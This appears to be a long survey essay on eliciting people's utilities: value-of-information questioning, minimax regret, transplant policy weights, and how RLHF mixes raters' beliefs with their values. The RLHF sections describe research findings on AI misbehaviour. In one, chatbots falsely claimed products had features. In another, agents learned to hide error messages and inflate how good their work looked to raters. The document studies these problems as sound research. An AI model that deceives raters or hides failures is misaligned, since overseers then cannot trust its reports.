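An assistant may have only a few minutes of a patient's attention, so it can't measure everything she cares about, but it rarely has to. If her operation has an 85% chance of success, she should have it whether she values life with her condition at 0.62 or 0.79, on a scale from 0 for a failed operation to 1 for a successful one. The assistant only needs to find out whether her value is above or below 0.85.

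The saving is much larger when there are many outcomes. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) studied prenatal testing for conditions such as Down's syndrome. The outcomes differ in which test the woman has (an early one, a later one that is less likely to cause a miscarriage, or none), the health of the fetus, whether the pregnancy ends early, what she learns, and whether she has a successful pregnancy later. That makes 108 combinations. *Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska and Koller, 2000) reports that interviewers in this field got through about ten outcomes an hour, so the full set would take nearly 11 hours. Practitioners said that inconsistent answers become much more common after the first few questions, as people tire.

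### The question that is worth most

Chajewska and colleagues start from what earlier patients wanted and ask a new patient only what they need to advise her. Their algorithm works like this:

1. Start with a prior, a probability distribution over the new patient's utilities, estimated from the utilities of earlier patients.
2. Find the decision with the highest expected utility under that distribution. The average utility of each outcome is enough for this.
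3. Estimate the expected loss from stopping now. To do this, draw many possible sets of utilities from the distribution, find the best decision for each, and average how much worse the current recommendation would be. If the average is below a chosen limit, stop and give the recommendation.
4. Otherwise, calculate the value of each possible question and ask the most valuable one.
5. Update the distribution to fit her answer and go back to step 2.

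The questions are standard gambles with a yes-or-no answer. If the gamble offers an 85% chance of the best outcome and the patient prefers the sure outcome, the sure outcome's utility is above 0.85. The algorithm can ask about a different outcome after every answer, instead of changing the chance until she has no preference.

The value of a question is how much it should improve the decision:

Value = P(yes) × (best expected utility after yes) + P(no) × (best expected utility after no) − (best expected utility now)

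Suppose the operation has an 85% chance of success and the assistant treats u, the utility of life with the condition, as equally likely to be anywhere from 0.6 to 1. The average is 0.8, so the assistant would recommend operating. This is a mistake if u is above 0.85, which has a probability of 0.375. In those cases u averages 0.925, so operating loses an average of 0.075 in utility. The expected loss from operating now is 0.375 × 0.075, or about 0.028.

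| Question | Chance of yes | Best decision after yes | Value | Expected loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is u above 0.70? | 75% | Either (a tie) | 0 | 0.028 |
| Is u above 0.80? | 50% | Decline | 0.025 | 0.003 |
| Is u above 0.85? | 37.5% | Decline | 0.028 | 0 |
| Is u above 0.90? | 25% | Decline | 0.025 | 0.003 |

Asking about 0.85 removes all of the expected loss, while asking about 0.70 removes none. A yes to 0.70 raises the average u only to 0.85, which equals the value of the operation, and a no confirms that she should operate. Chajewska and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions about the distribution, that the most valuable question about an outcome is always at a point where two decisions tie. The algorithm therefore needs to compare only a few questions, even though the gamble could use any probability.

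They tested the algorithm on the recorded utilities of 51 pregnant women, repeatedly estimating the prior from four-fifths of the women and testing on the rest. With the looser of two limits on expected loss, the algorithm asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's assumed age, and the average utility loss from its advice was 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the stricter limit, it asked 5.9 to 9.0 questions, and the average loss fell to between 0.001 and 0.015. The largest loss for any one woman was much higher, at 0.28 with the looser limit and 0.087 with the stricter one.

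The questions were also fairly easy to answer. People answer most reliably when the gamble is clearly better or worse than the sure outcome, and the chance in the first question was typically 0.41 away from the woman's own utility. But the women's answers came from a database, so the test didn't capture the effects of people getting tired or changing their minds during questioning.

An answer may be useless once the threshold changes, as with yes-or-no questions about probabilities. An assistant that expects to make many decisions for a patient therefore has a reason to learn more than the current decision requires.

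### Looking several questions ahead

The value formula considers only one question at a time. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example in which this fails. Six outcomes are arranged in a ring. The user values two neighbouring outcomes at about 0.95 each and the other four at about 0.05 each. The system considers all six neighbouring pairs equally likely to be the favourites. For each pair, there is a decision that produces one or the other with equal chances. A seventh decision guarantees a safe outcome worth about 0.75.

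Suppose the system learns that the user loves one particular outcome. Two pairs are still possible, and betting on either has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.725, which is still worse than the safe option. Since no single answer would change the decision, the one-step method gives every question a value of zero and recommends the safe option without asking anything. Yet two or three accurate answers would identify the pair and raise the expected utility to 0.95, so asking would be well worthwhile even after deducting Boutilier's 0.02 per question.

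Boutilier treats the whole interview as a planning problem, specifically a partially observable Markov decision process whose hidden state is the user's utilities. At each step, the system either asks a question, which incurs a penalty, or makes a final decision. A question's value depends on what the system could achieve with it and all the questions that might follow.

This is hard to compute. In a problem with four outcomes, Boutilier's program needed over three hours of preparation, after which it could choose each question in a few hundredths of a second. Its approximations sometimes caused loops or nonsensical questions. Computers are much faster now, but the number of possible interviews still grows very quickly with their length.

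Planning several questions ahead may also gain little in ordinary cases. *Project Hermes* (2026), a system for checking health predictions from wearable devices, got 94% as much information by choosing one question at a time as by planning three questions ahead, and choosing took one or two seconds instead of more than 30. The test used synthetic data and measured information gained rather than improvement in decisions. Planning ahead is most useful when answers matter mainly in combination, and when many people face the same decision, so the preparation is needed only once.

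### Deciding without a prior

Both methods need a prior, which may be hard to find for an unusual patient. Minimax regret needs only the range of possible utilities. A decision's regret is how much worse it is than the best decision, judged by the person's true utilities. The assistant finds the largest regret each decision could have, then picks the decision with the smallest one.

In our example, operating is worst if u is 1, when the patient loses 0.15. Declining is worst if u is 0.6, when she loses 0.25. The assistant should therefore operate, as before. But suppose the operation has only a 75% chance of success, and records of similar patients put the average u at 0.68. An assistant that used this prior would operate. Under minimax regret it would decline, however unlikely it is that u is 1, because she could lose up to 0.25 from operating but at most 0.15 from declining.

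Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, acknowledge that many people find the rule too cautious. They defend it partly because it gives a guarantee, whereas a recommendation that is nearly the best on average can still be very bad for a particular person. Clients who use such software for procurement have complained about this.

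The obvious rule for choosing the next question is to pick the one whose less helpful answer would reduce maximum regret the most. In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, Wang and Boutilier tested this rule in simulated auctions. It always ran out of useful questions within five steps, with maximum regret still averaging 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Within 20 questions, a rule that weighted the two answers by their probabilities brought average maximum regret below 0.1 and the actual loss close to zero. This second rule requires a probability distribution over utilities, but only for choosing questions. If the distribution is wrong, the interview may take longer, but maximum regret is still a valid upper limit on the loss.

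Boutilier and colleagues also tested their methods on much larger problems with simulated users. In a car-rental problem with 150 unknown utility parameters, the best methods reduced maximum regret from 18% of the best achievable utility to under 2% after 80 questions. These methods asked mainly about utilities that affected the current recommendation. A method that always narrowed the widest remaining range did much worse because it asked about cars that no one could rent.

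For most patients, the one-step method is probably the best of the three, because hospitals often have data on similar people and a patient won't answer 80 questions. Minimax regret is better for a buyer who will sit through a long interview and wants a limit on the possible loss, or when any prior would be a guess.

### When the answers are wrong

Boutilier's planning method allows for mistakes by giving each type of question a fixed chance of a wrong answer, so an answer makes some utilities less likely without ruling them out. The same correction works for a single question: if our patient answers wrongly 10% of the time, the value of asking whether u is above 0.85 falls from 0.028 to about 0.018. If she answers wrongly more than about 26% of the time, the question is worth nothing, because the assistant should operate whatever she says.

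Assuming a fixed error rate is probably too pessimistic here, since people make most of their mistakes when the two options are nearly equal. A patient with a u of 0.86 who agrees to the operation by mistake loses only 0.01.

Mistakes are more serious under minimax regret because each answer permanently excludes part of the range. If u is really 0.95 and the patient says it is below 0.85, the assistant operates and reports a maximum regret of zero, although her actual regret is 0.10. Both minimax papers leave such errors to future work. One remedy is to add a margin, so that the assistant treats "below 0.85" as "below 0.90" and reports a maximum regret of 0.05. This protects her only from errors smaller than the margin.

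None of these corrections deals with the biases of the standard gamble. Asking again can average out random mistakes, but these biases push a patient's answers in the same direction every time.

### What people want from a transplant system

The most complete recent example, covering both asking people and acting on their answers, concerns donor hearts in the United States. Earlier studies of organ allocation usually asked people which patient should have priority or which patient characteristics mattered most. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) argues that this confuses means with ends. Someone who favours the sicker of two patients may want fewer deaths on the waiting list, but whether that rule reduces deaths is a factual question, so a choice between patients mixes the person's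 values with their beliefs about how the system works.

Participants in the study therefore compared results for the whole country, and a simulator was used to predict which policies would produce them. In one comparison, option B gave heart recipients an average of 10.4 extra years of life, compared with 9.7 under option A, and had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list. But it provided 95 fewer transplants a year, including 55 fewer for people from disadvantaged communities. Participants could choose either option or say the choice was too close to call.

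Each option had six features, and the study assumed that a person's utility was a weighted sum of them. Zilberstein and colleagues proved that without a restriction like this, the number of questions needed could grow exponentially with the number of features. They wanted to learn all the weights, not just what they needed to choose among today's policies, because the available policies will change.

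Their algorithm has two phases. The first keeps track of every combination of weights that fits the answers so far and chooses comparisons that cut through the middle of this range, so that either answer rules out a large part of it. This works quickly at first but can stall before the weights are precise. The second phase starts after at most 30 questions and uses a list of millions of hypothetical results, scaled so that each person's favourite has the same proportions as their weights. The person ranks a small random sample of these results through pairwise comparisons, and the algorithm uses the ranking to eliminate many others that can't be the favourite. It repeats this until it can find the favourite.

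If the answers contain no errors, the second phase is guaranteed to reach the chosen precision, and the expected number of questions has an upper bound. In simulations, the combined algorithm needed fewer questions than either phase alone or a version of minimax regret. Another algorithm needed about as few questions, but the combined algorithm had 30% less error when answers were noisy.

Twenty-six people from academic communities completed the interview, answering 39.8 questions on average and between 17 and 74 individually. The study excluded people who gave up, typically after about eight questions, so the results come from the more patient volunteers. On average, the participants gave these weights:

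| Feature | Average weight |
|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 0.37 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 |
| Share of the waiting list receiving a transplant within a year | 0.12 |
| Transplant rate for patients who are hard to match biologically | 0.10 |
| Transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities | 0.09 |
| Distance the heart travels | 0.04 |

As a check on the weights, each person answered another ten randomly chosen questions. The weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80.0% without those that were too close to call. Most errors involved options with similar scores, and accuracy rose to 93.6% when errors on options scoring within 0.1 of each other were also ignored.

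Thirteen participants had also explained their choices in writing, so Zilberstein and colleagues tested whether language models could use these explanations to predict answers better. The weights predicted 82.3% of this group's answers. The best language model predicted 73.1% from the answers and explanations, and 79.2% when it was also given the weights. The latter result is only four answers out of 130 below that of the weights alone, but the explanations clearly didn't give the models an advantage.

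Finally, the study trained an allocation policy to maximise the average utility function and tested it on simulated transplants using real records from April to December 2019. The policy scored 0.441, the current US policy scored 0.308, and the best possible allocation with perfect knowledge of the future scored 0.466. Zilberstein and colleagues report the first two scores as 95% and 66% of the best possible score, but those percentages depend on the utility scale's arbitrary zero point. The new policy closed 84% of the gap between the current policy and the best possible one, a measure that doesn't depend on the zero point.

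However, a simple policy of giving each heart to the patient who would gain the most years of life scored 0.430, closing 77% of the gap without using the elicited weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from putting more emphasis on years of life, which anyone might have suggested without elicitation. The weights mattered more for fairness. The new policy gave transplants to 66.2% of patients from disadvantaged communities, compared with 60.8% under the simple policy and 58.8% under the current one.

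### Language models as interviewers

All these methods assume that someone has already listed the outcomes and features that matter. A language model can suggest them during a conversation and choose the questions too. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people for up to five minutes about which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal bread, or what counts as a valid email address. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new cases. Li, Tamkin and colleagues called the method generative active task elicitation (GATE).

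The study had 388 participants across all the methods. The interviews led to better final predictions than instructions people wrote themselves in six of ten comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better in every subject, though the study was too small to confirm this for the moral questions. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing instructions. The interviews may have helped partly because people forget cases when they write rules. One participant wrote that addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". The study found no sign that talking to the model had changed what people wanted.

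GPT-4 chose those questions without calculating how useful they would be. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such a calculation would help. In its system, OPEN, GPT-4 lists ten features of news articles, a statistical model chooses the comparison that should reveal most about how much the user cares about each feature, and GPT-4 turns that comparison into an ordinary question. The test had about 40 people per method. When the statistical model predicted users' preferences, its predictions were better with OPEN's comparisons than with ones GPT-4 had chosen. But when GPT-4 made the predictions, its own open-ended questions did far better than either kind of comparison. OPEN's questions and predictions together did best overall.

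Some users complained that the open-ended interviewer repeated itself or seemed to have "its own 'agenda'". Both studies used GPT-4, which is several generations old, so they are weak evidence of how well a current model would choose questions.

OPEN also chooses questions by how much information they provide, and the most informative question may not be the one that most improves the decision. Suppose our patient's operation has a 95% chance of success and u is again equally likely to be anywhere from 0.6 to 1. Asking whether u is above 0.8 is the most informative yes-or-no question, because it divides the possibilities in half. But it doesn't improve the decision, since operating is the better choice after either answer. Asking whether u is above 0.95 provides less information but removes all of the expected loss.

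Several systems from 2026 focus more directly on how the answers will be used. *VISTA* (2026) chooses survey questions by how much they should help predict a person's answers to a particular set of other questions. It stops when the best remaining question is expected to help only a small fraction as much as the first was. This saves time, but unlike a limit on expected loss, it doesn't show how bad a wrong decision might be. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), a language model lists what a user might have meant, with a probability for each meaning, and estimates the value of answering immediately.

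Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models weigh the expected benefit of a question against the effort of answering it. In four tasks, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned rules. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests such agents on missing facts rather than values. A solver calculates how much each fact could change the best plan, so the test can help distinguish an agent that failed to ask from one that asked but planned badly.

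These results favour having a language model find what to ask about and a separate calculation choose among the possible questions. The calculation can't select a question about something missing from its list of outcomes. For example, our patient might want to put off the operation until after her daughter's wedding next month. No question about u would reveal this, but she would probably mention it if the assistant began by asking what was on her mind.

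## Separating beliefs from values in the human feedback used for training

An assistant that interviews a patient has already learned a lot from other people's feedback about what people want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare a language model's answers to the same prompt. Developers fit a reward model to these comparisons, then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Each comparison is an overall judgement, so a rater's factual mistake can affect the scores in the same way as a difference in values.

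### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and produces a single number, r. To turn two of these numbers into a prediction, developers usually use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) gives it as

Probability that a rater prefers A to B = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The formula's prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. It predicts that half of raters will prefer A if the scores are equal, 73% if A scores 1 point more, and 95% if A scores 3 points more.

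Developers then adjust the model to bring its predictions as close as possible to the raters' choices. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy, which *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) also uses. Suppose 82 out of 100 raters prefer A, and let P be the predicted probability of preferring A. The error is

−82 × ln(P) − 18 × ln(1 − P)

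This is lowest at P = 0.82, where A scores ln(82/18), or about 1.5, more than B. Real datasets rarely have 100 ratings of the same pair, so the model has to learn from many pairs which kinds of answers raters prefer. Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the comparisons and has the same weakness.

### A convincing answer and a cautious one

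Suppose a user asks a factual question. Answer A makes a definite claim, which is worth 1 to the rater if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Answer B is cautious and worth 0.6. The rater thinks A is 90% likely to be correct, but the true figure is 30%.

Value of A with the rater's probability = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

Value of A with the true probability = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

The rater prefers A, although B is better by the rater's own values. If each unit of value adds 5 points to the score, A's apparent lead of 0.3 becomes 1.5 points, and 82% of such raters choose A. Only 18% would choose A if they knew the true probability.

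The comparisons don't show which number is wrong. Raters who knew that A was 30% likely to be correct, but thought a correct answer was worth 3, would make the same choices. The wife's bets raised the same problem, but here the language model can also influence the belief. A gains a point if a more confident tone raises the raters' probability from 0.7 to 0.9, but nothing if better research doubles its true chance of being correct without making it more convincing. Training therefore favours convincing answers over correct ones wherever raters can't tell them apart.

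Such influence is realistic. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that arguments written by language models changed how plausible people judged an answer to be. Honest raters don't solve the problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that an evaluator who can't see the truth can at best reward answers that match their own best guess.

Raters also make forecasts without being asked to. In work on simulated robots, raters often compare short clips, and the standard method assumes they add up the rewards within each clip. But *SP3O* (2026) notes that people also consider how promising the situation looks at the end of the clip. A robot that finishes next to its goal looks better than one that has moved away from it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a 2022 finding that differences in regret predict people's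 choices better than differences in total reward.

With separate elicitation, the developers would ask the rater only for the utilities, which are 1, 0 and 0.6. With these utilities, A is the better answer only if it is more than 60% likely to be correct. The developers would then estimate that probability another way, for instance by running the code, looking up the claim, or checking a sample of similar answers. If the probability is 30%, B is the better answer.

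Asking another language model which answer is better is an unreliable check. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers, such as a database command that deletes every user instead of only inactive ones. They then had models revise the answers with and without simulated user feedback. When only the revision with feedback fixed the error, the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred that revision 81% of the time if a small model wrote the revisions, but only 55% if a larger one did.

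In real conversations, the figures were 54% and 34%, but these are less certain because human checkers agreed only weakly with the automatic test of whether a revision had fixed the problem. Still, the results suggest that a judge comparing whole answers can make the same kind of mistake as a human rater, and that checking the particular claim is safer.

### Rating answers after seeing the consequences

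Another solution is to let raters see what an answer leads to before they judge it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with chatbots that give advice. The method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, simulates the user's decision and its outcome before the rater gives feedback. The rater no longer has to predict the outcome, so training rewards the chatbot less for raising false hopes.

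In the main experiment, a customer in an online shop needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot had a table of three products, each with a price and eight features, but the customer had to ask about them. Buying nothing had a utility of 0, and buying an unsuitable product −1. The utility of buying a suitable product was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

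A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and compared pairs of conversations, either immediately or after learning the outcome. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons for each kind of advice and used them to train two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot said two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and utility both rose, and the chatbot said none of the televisions had 8K resolution. Hindsight feedback also improved utility in restaurant recommendations and course advice.

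The group then had 200 people use the trained chatbots in ten shopping scenarios, with half the people in each scenario using each version.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

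Before they learned the outcome, people were about equally satisfied with both chatbots, so ratings collected then would not have shown which one was misleading them. The experimenters assigned participants their needs, so the study shows that feedback given in hindsight makes a chatbot more accurate and useful, but not that it recovers people's own values. The training feedback also came from a simulated customer, and outcomes are easy to simulate when a table lists every feature.

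The consequences of medical or legal advice are much harder to simulate. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to mislead, as long as its errors don't depend on what the chatbot says. This is true, but raters can still rank the answers wrongly. If the simulation made answer A correct 90% of the time, raters would still favour A over B, although the chatbot wouldn't gain anything by making A sound more certain.

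Comparisons made in hindsight also lose information about the size of gains and losses. Suppose answer A has a utility of 1 when it is correct and 0 when it is incorrect, while answer B always has a utility of 0.6. If A is correct 55% of the time, its expected utility is 0.55, so B is better. But a rater who knows whether A was correct prefers it in 55% of comparisons, so the reward model scores A higher. If raters reported utilities instead, the training data would include the fact that a correct A is only 0.4 better than B, while an incorrect A is 0.6 worse.

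Some recent methods get hindsight from other sources. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the user's next message, such as a complaint that they had asked for only a yes or no. The model reconsiders its answer given that message, and training then lowers the probability of words it would no longer choose. This hindsight comes from real users, but it covers only problems they notice during the conversation. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, people compare simulated behaviour and give safety reasons for their choices, which provides more information than the choices alone.

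### When raters see only part of what happened

Raters often can't see everything an AI agent did. A chatbot may read web pages that the user never opens, and few people would read a log thousands of lines long. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what a system learns from such raters.

In their model, the rater sees a log and assigns a probability to each sequence of events that could have produced it. The value of the log to the rater, V, is the average value of those sequences, weighted by the probabilities. Then

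Probability of preferring log 1 to log 2 = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (V₁ − V₂)))

where β is how reliably the rater picks the log that seems better. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with beliefs included. Ordinary training treats V as the value of what really happened, so it rewards behaviour for how good it looks.

One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, for illustration, that a failed installation is worth −1 if the error is visible and −3 if the agent hides it, and that not trying is worth 0. When the log shows nothing, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it didn't try. An empty log is then worth 0.1 × (−3) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.3 to the rater, which is better than the −1 for a visible error, so the agent learns to hide errors. A rater who thought the chance of a hidden failure was above one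 third would not reward hiding them.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent makes the rater overestimate its results more than the best policy would, which makes it look better. A rater who is too suspicious causes a different problem, overjustification, in which the agent accepts worse results to avoid being underrated. For example, if the rater assumes that the agent skipped any step the log doesn't show, the agent learns to produce a long log that the user doesn't want. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

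Suppose the same events always produce the same log, and the best policy doesn't look best to the rater. They prove that any policy that training finds that does look best must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

A developer who knows a rater's beliefs can sometimes infer the rater's values. Earlier work showed that if raters see everything that happens, unlimited comparisons determine the value of every sequence of events, up to a constant added to all of them. If raters see only a partial log, the comparisons reveal only the average value of the sequences that could have produced each log, weighted by how likely the rater considers them. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. If the rater considers both cases equally likely and values the log at 6, the two cases could be worth 6 each, or 12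 with the messages off and 0 with them on. The second set of values would give the agent a reason to hide errors.

We can recover the rater's values, again up to a constant, only if any change to the rewards that alters a sequence's value also alters how the logs compare. This condition holds in the example with the long log but not in the one with hidden errors. When it holds, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes about their values.

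Lang and colleagues tested the idea in four toy cases with a simulated rater. Ordinary training never produced the best policy, while training that took the rater's beliefs into account produced it in three cases. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because the feedback in that case left the values ambiguous.

### Modelling what the rater believed

Nobody could write down a rater's probabilities for every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest a simpler model in which the rater thinks about features, such as whether an answer is correct. The rating is the sum of the features' values, each multiplied by how much of the feature the rater believes is present. The true value is the same sum, calculated with the amounts actually present.

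In our example, correctness is the only feature of answer A that matters. If the rater gives A a rating of 0.9 and we know they believed it was 90% likely to be correct, a correct answer must be worth 0.9 / 0.9 = 1. The true probability is 30%, so A is worth 0.3 and B is better. The developers can work out the rater's utility without asking for it, as long as they know the rater's belief.

The same calculation works with several features. Lang and Forré imagine a child called Alice who rates four stories, and four features that might matter to her:

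| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Only one set of values fits these ratings: −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. A storyteller can use these values to predict how much she would like any other story with known features.

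In general, the ratings are enough if the true features of every possible answer are a weighted sum of the feature combinations the rater believed they saw. Prior knowledge about the rater's values can make up for missing ratings. For example, Alice wouldn't need to rate the third story if we already knew that her values for scariness and moral lessons were equal and opposite.

The method fails when the rater never notices an important feature. In another example, a programmer rates four pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. The ratings then contain no information about how bad the programmer considers security flaws, and a system could even infer that flaws are good. Adding one piece of code in which the programmer notices a flaw solves this, even if they still miss the original one. However, the developers must know which flaw the programmer missed.

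Developers won't know exactly how a rater thinks. Lang and Forré show that developers can instead use a richer model if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the rater's own model allows. If the ratings determine the true values in the richer model, developers can use it to infer those values correctly. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large AI model, but they did not test this. A richer model may need more ratings, because it can leave more possibilities open.

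Two papers address related problems. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) treats a user's beliefs, goals and mood as hidden facts that the system must estimate, and proves a limit on the error in the learned rewards. *VRM* (2026) uses scores on several dimensions to separate the importance of different objectives from the features of an answer. This is closer to eliciting beliefs and values separately than using a single score is, but it doesn't fix errors in the correctness score.

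Existing datasets are little help in estimating raters' beliefs because, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes, they typically contain the prompt, the answers and the choice, but almost nothing about the rater's state of mind. The easiest way to learn these beliefs may be to ask raters how likely they think each answer is to be correct.

### The case for keeping holistic judgements

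For some answers, there is little to separate. Someone comparing two poems can see everything they care about, and splitting the judgement into parts would probably leave something out. Even for factual answers, raters may care about things that the questioner didn't list. For example, a rater might dislike answer B because it sounds condescending. A comparison would reflect that dislike, but the utilities of a correct, an incorrect and a cautious answer would not.

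People also struggle to explain what they want. A participant in *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of how people give feedback to chatbots, reported knowing what they wanted but not how to say it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues provide some evidence that users know things models miss. In real conversations, feedback raised the rate at which models fixed problems from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. But users gave this feedback in words and often explained what was wrong, which they can't do by simply choosing between answers.

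The other objection is that separate elicitation takes more work. A comparison takes one click, while separate elicitation requires utilities for each kind of outcome and a probability for each answer. The utilities can be reused, so most of the work is in checking the answers. Developers could check only a sample. If they check 200 confident answers and 60 are correct, the estimate of 30% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is accurate enough to show that such answers fall short of the 60% threshold. However, a sample won't show which of the unchecked answers are correct, and some claims are hard for anyone to check.

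It is also unclear how much knowledge holistic judgements contain. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) examines cases where people rated the same or similar material more than once. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In a dataset about harmful requests, 16.7% of ratings of requests with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points.

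These mistakes may not average out. People who rated more consistently gave harm scores about 13 points higher, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests. This doesn't show that the consistent raters were right, because someone who rates nearly everything as very harmful will also look consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model. Separate questions could have the same problem, since a rater who gives a cautious answer 0.6 one day may give it a different number the next.

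A reasonable compromise is to use comparisons for qualities that raters can judge directly, such as tone and clarity, and to check facts separately. Developers would still have to decide how much weight to give tone relative to correctness, which is a question about values.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Some critics think satisfying preferences is the wrong aim, even if developers could measure them perfectly. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to what they call the preferentist approach, which treats human values as preferences and tries to satisfy them. They argue that people form preferences from reasons and values, so a preference alone leaves out much of what matters. For example, two raters might both choose answer B over answer A, one because B is honest and the other because A is rude, and they would then want different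 things from the next answer.

They also argue that some values can't be placed on a single scale, that a rational person doesn't have to maximise expected utility, and that expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. These objections apply to separate elicitation at least as much as to comparisons, because separate elicitation makes utilities explicit and then maximises their expected value.

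Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align AI systems with standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected would negotiate. If a user who dislikes caution gives answer B a utility of only 0.2, the calculation selects answer A even though A is 70% likely to be wrong. A standard of honesty for assistants, by contrast, might allow A only if the assistant also said how uncertain it was.

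Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never defined values and relied heavily on preferences instead. They found the papers through citations of four influential works, including two on RLHF for language models, so the sample probably overstates how common this is in the field. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, suggest that some of the apparent agreement on "human preferences" is only verbal, because people use the term loosely, often to mean values in general.

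Preferences can also change in response to the AI system. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that whether a system satisfies people's expressed preferences can't show whether it respects those preferences or shapes them. Hindsight feedback doesn't solve this, since someone whose tastes have changed may be sincerely satisfied with the result.

Critics of preference matching also disagree about what should replace it. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) also rejects preference matching, but warns that negotiated standards could endorse harmful values if the negotiators hold them. It proposes non-negotiable minimum standards.

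Defenders of preference learning argue that inconsistency doesn't make preferences meaningless. If someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, this may be a weak preference worth learning from. Ghafouri and colleagues agree, provided that the person has a preference at all and isn't just reacting to the wording. Defenders also argue that better statistical models can allow for differences between raters and questions. But a model that corrects for noise still needs a way to tell a change of mind from a random answer.

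Defenders can also say that existing methods work well enough in practice, because many errors average out over a large number of ratings. This is plausible for random errors, but not for errors caused by a false belief that most raters share. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that reward learning can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against each other. Much of the dispute is therefore about general-purpose assistants.

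Negotiated standards don't avoid elicitation either, because someone still has to ask people which standards they would accept. Their answers depend partly on what they expect each standard to do. For example, a person may support requiring assistants to always recommend a doctor because they think this saves lives, then oppose the rule after learning that it leads people to ignore the advice. Recording only their support would mix their beliefs with their values, as a rating of answer A does.

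## Asking an AI system for its probabilities and testing the answers

An AI assistant that advises a patient on an operation needs the probability of success as well as the patient's utilities, and it may have to estimate that probability itself. Someone then has to find out what the language model believes. In some ways a model is easier to question than a patient. It doesn't get tired, and a questioner can ask it the same thing a hundred times in separate conversations, so that no answer affects the next. But training has shaped everything it writes, and a stated probability like "80%" may have little to do with how it would act.

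### Ways to ask

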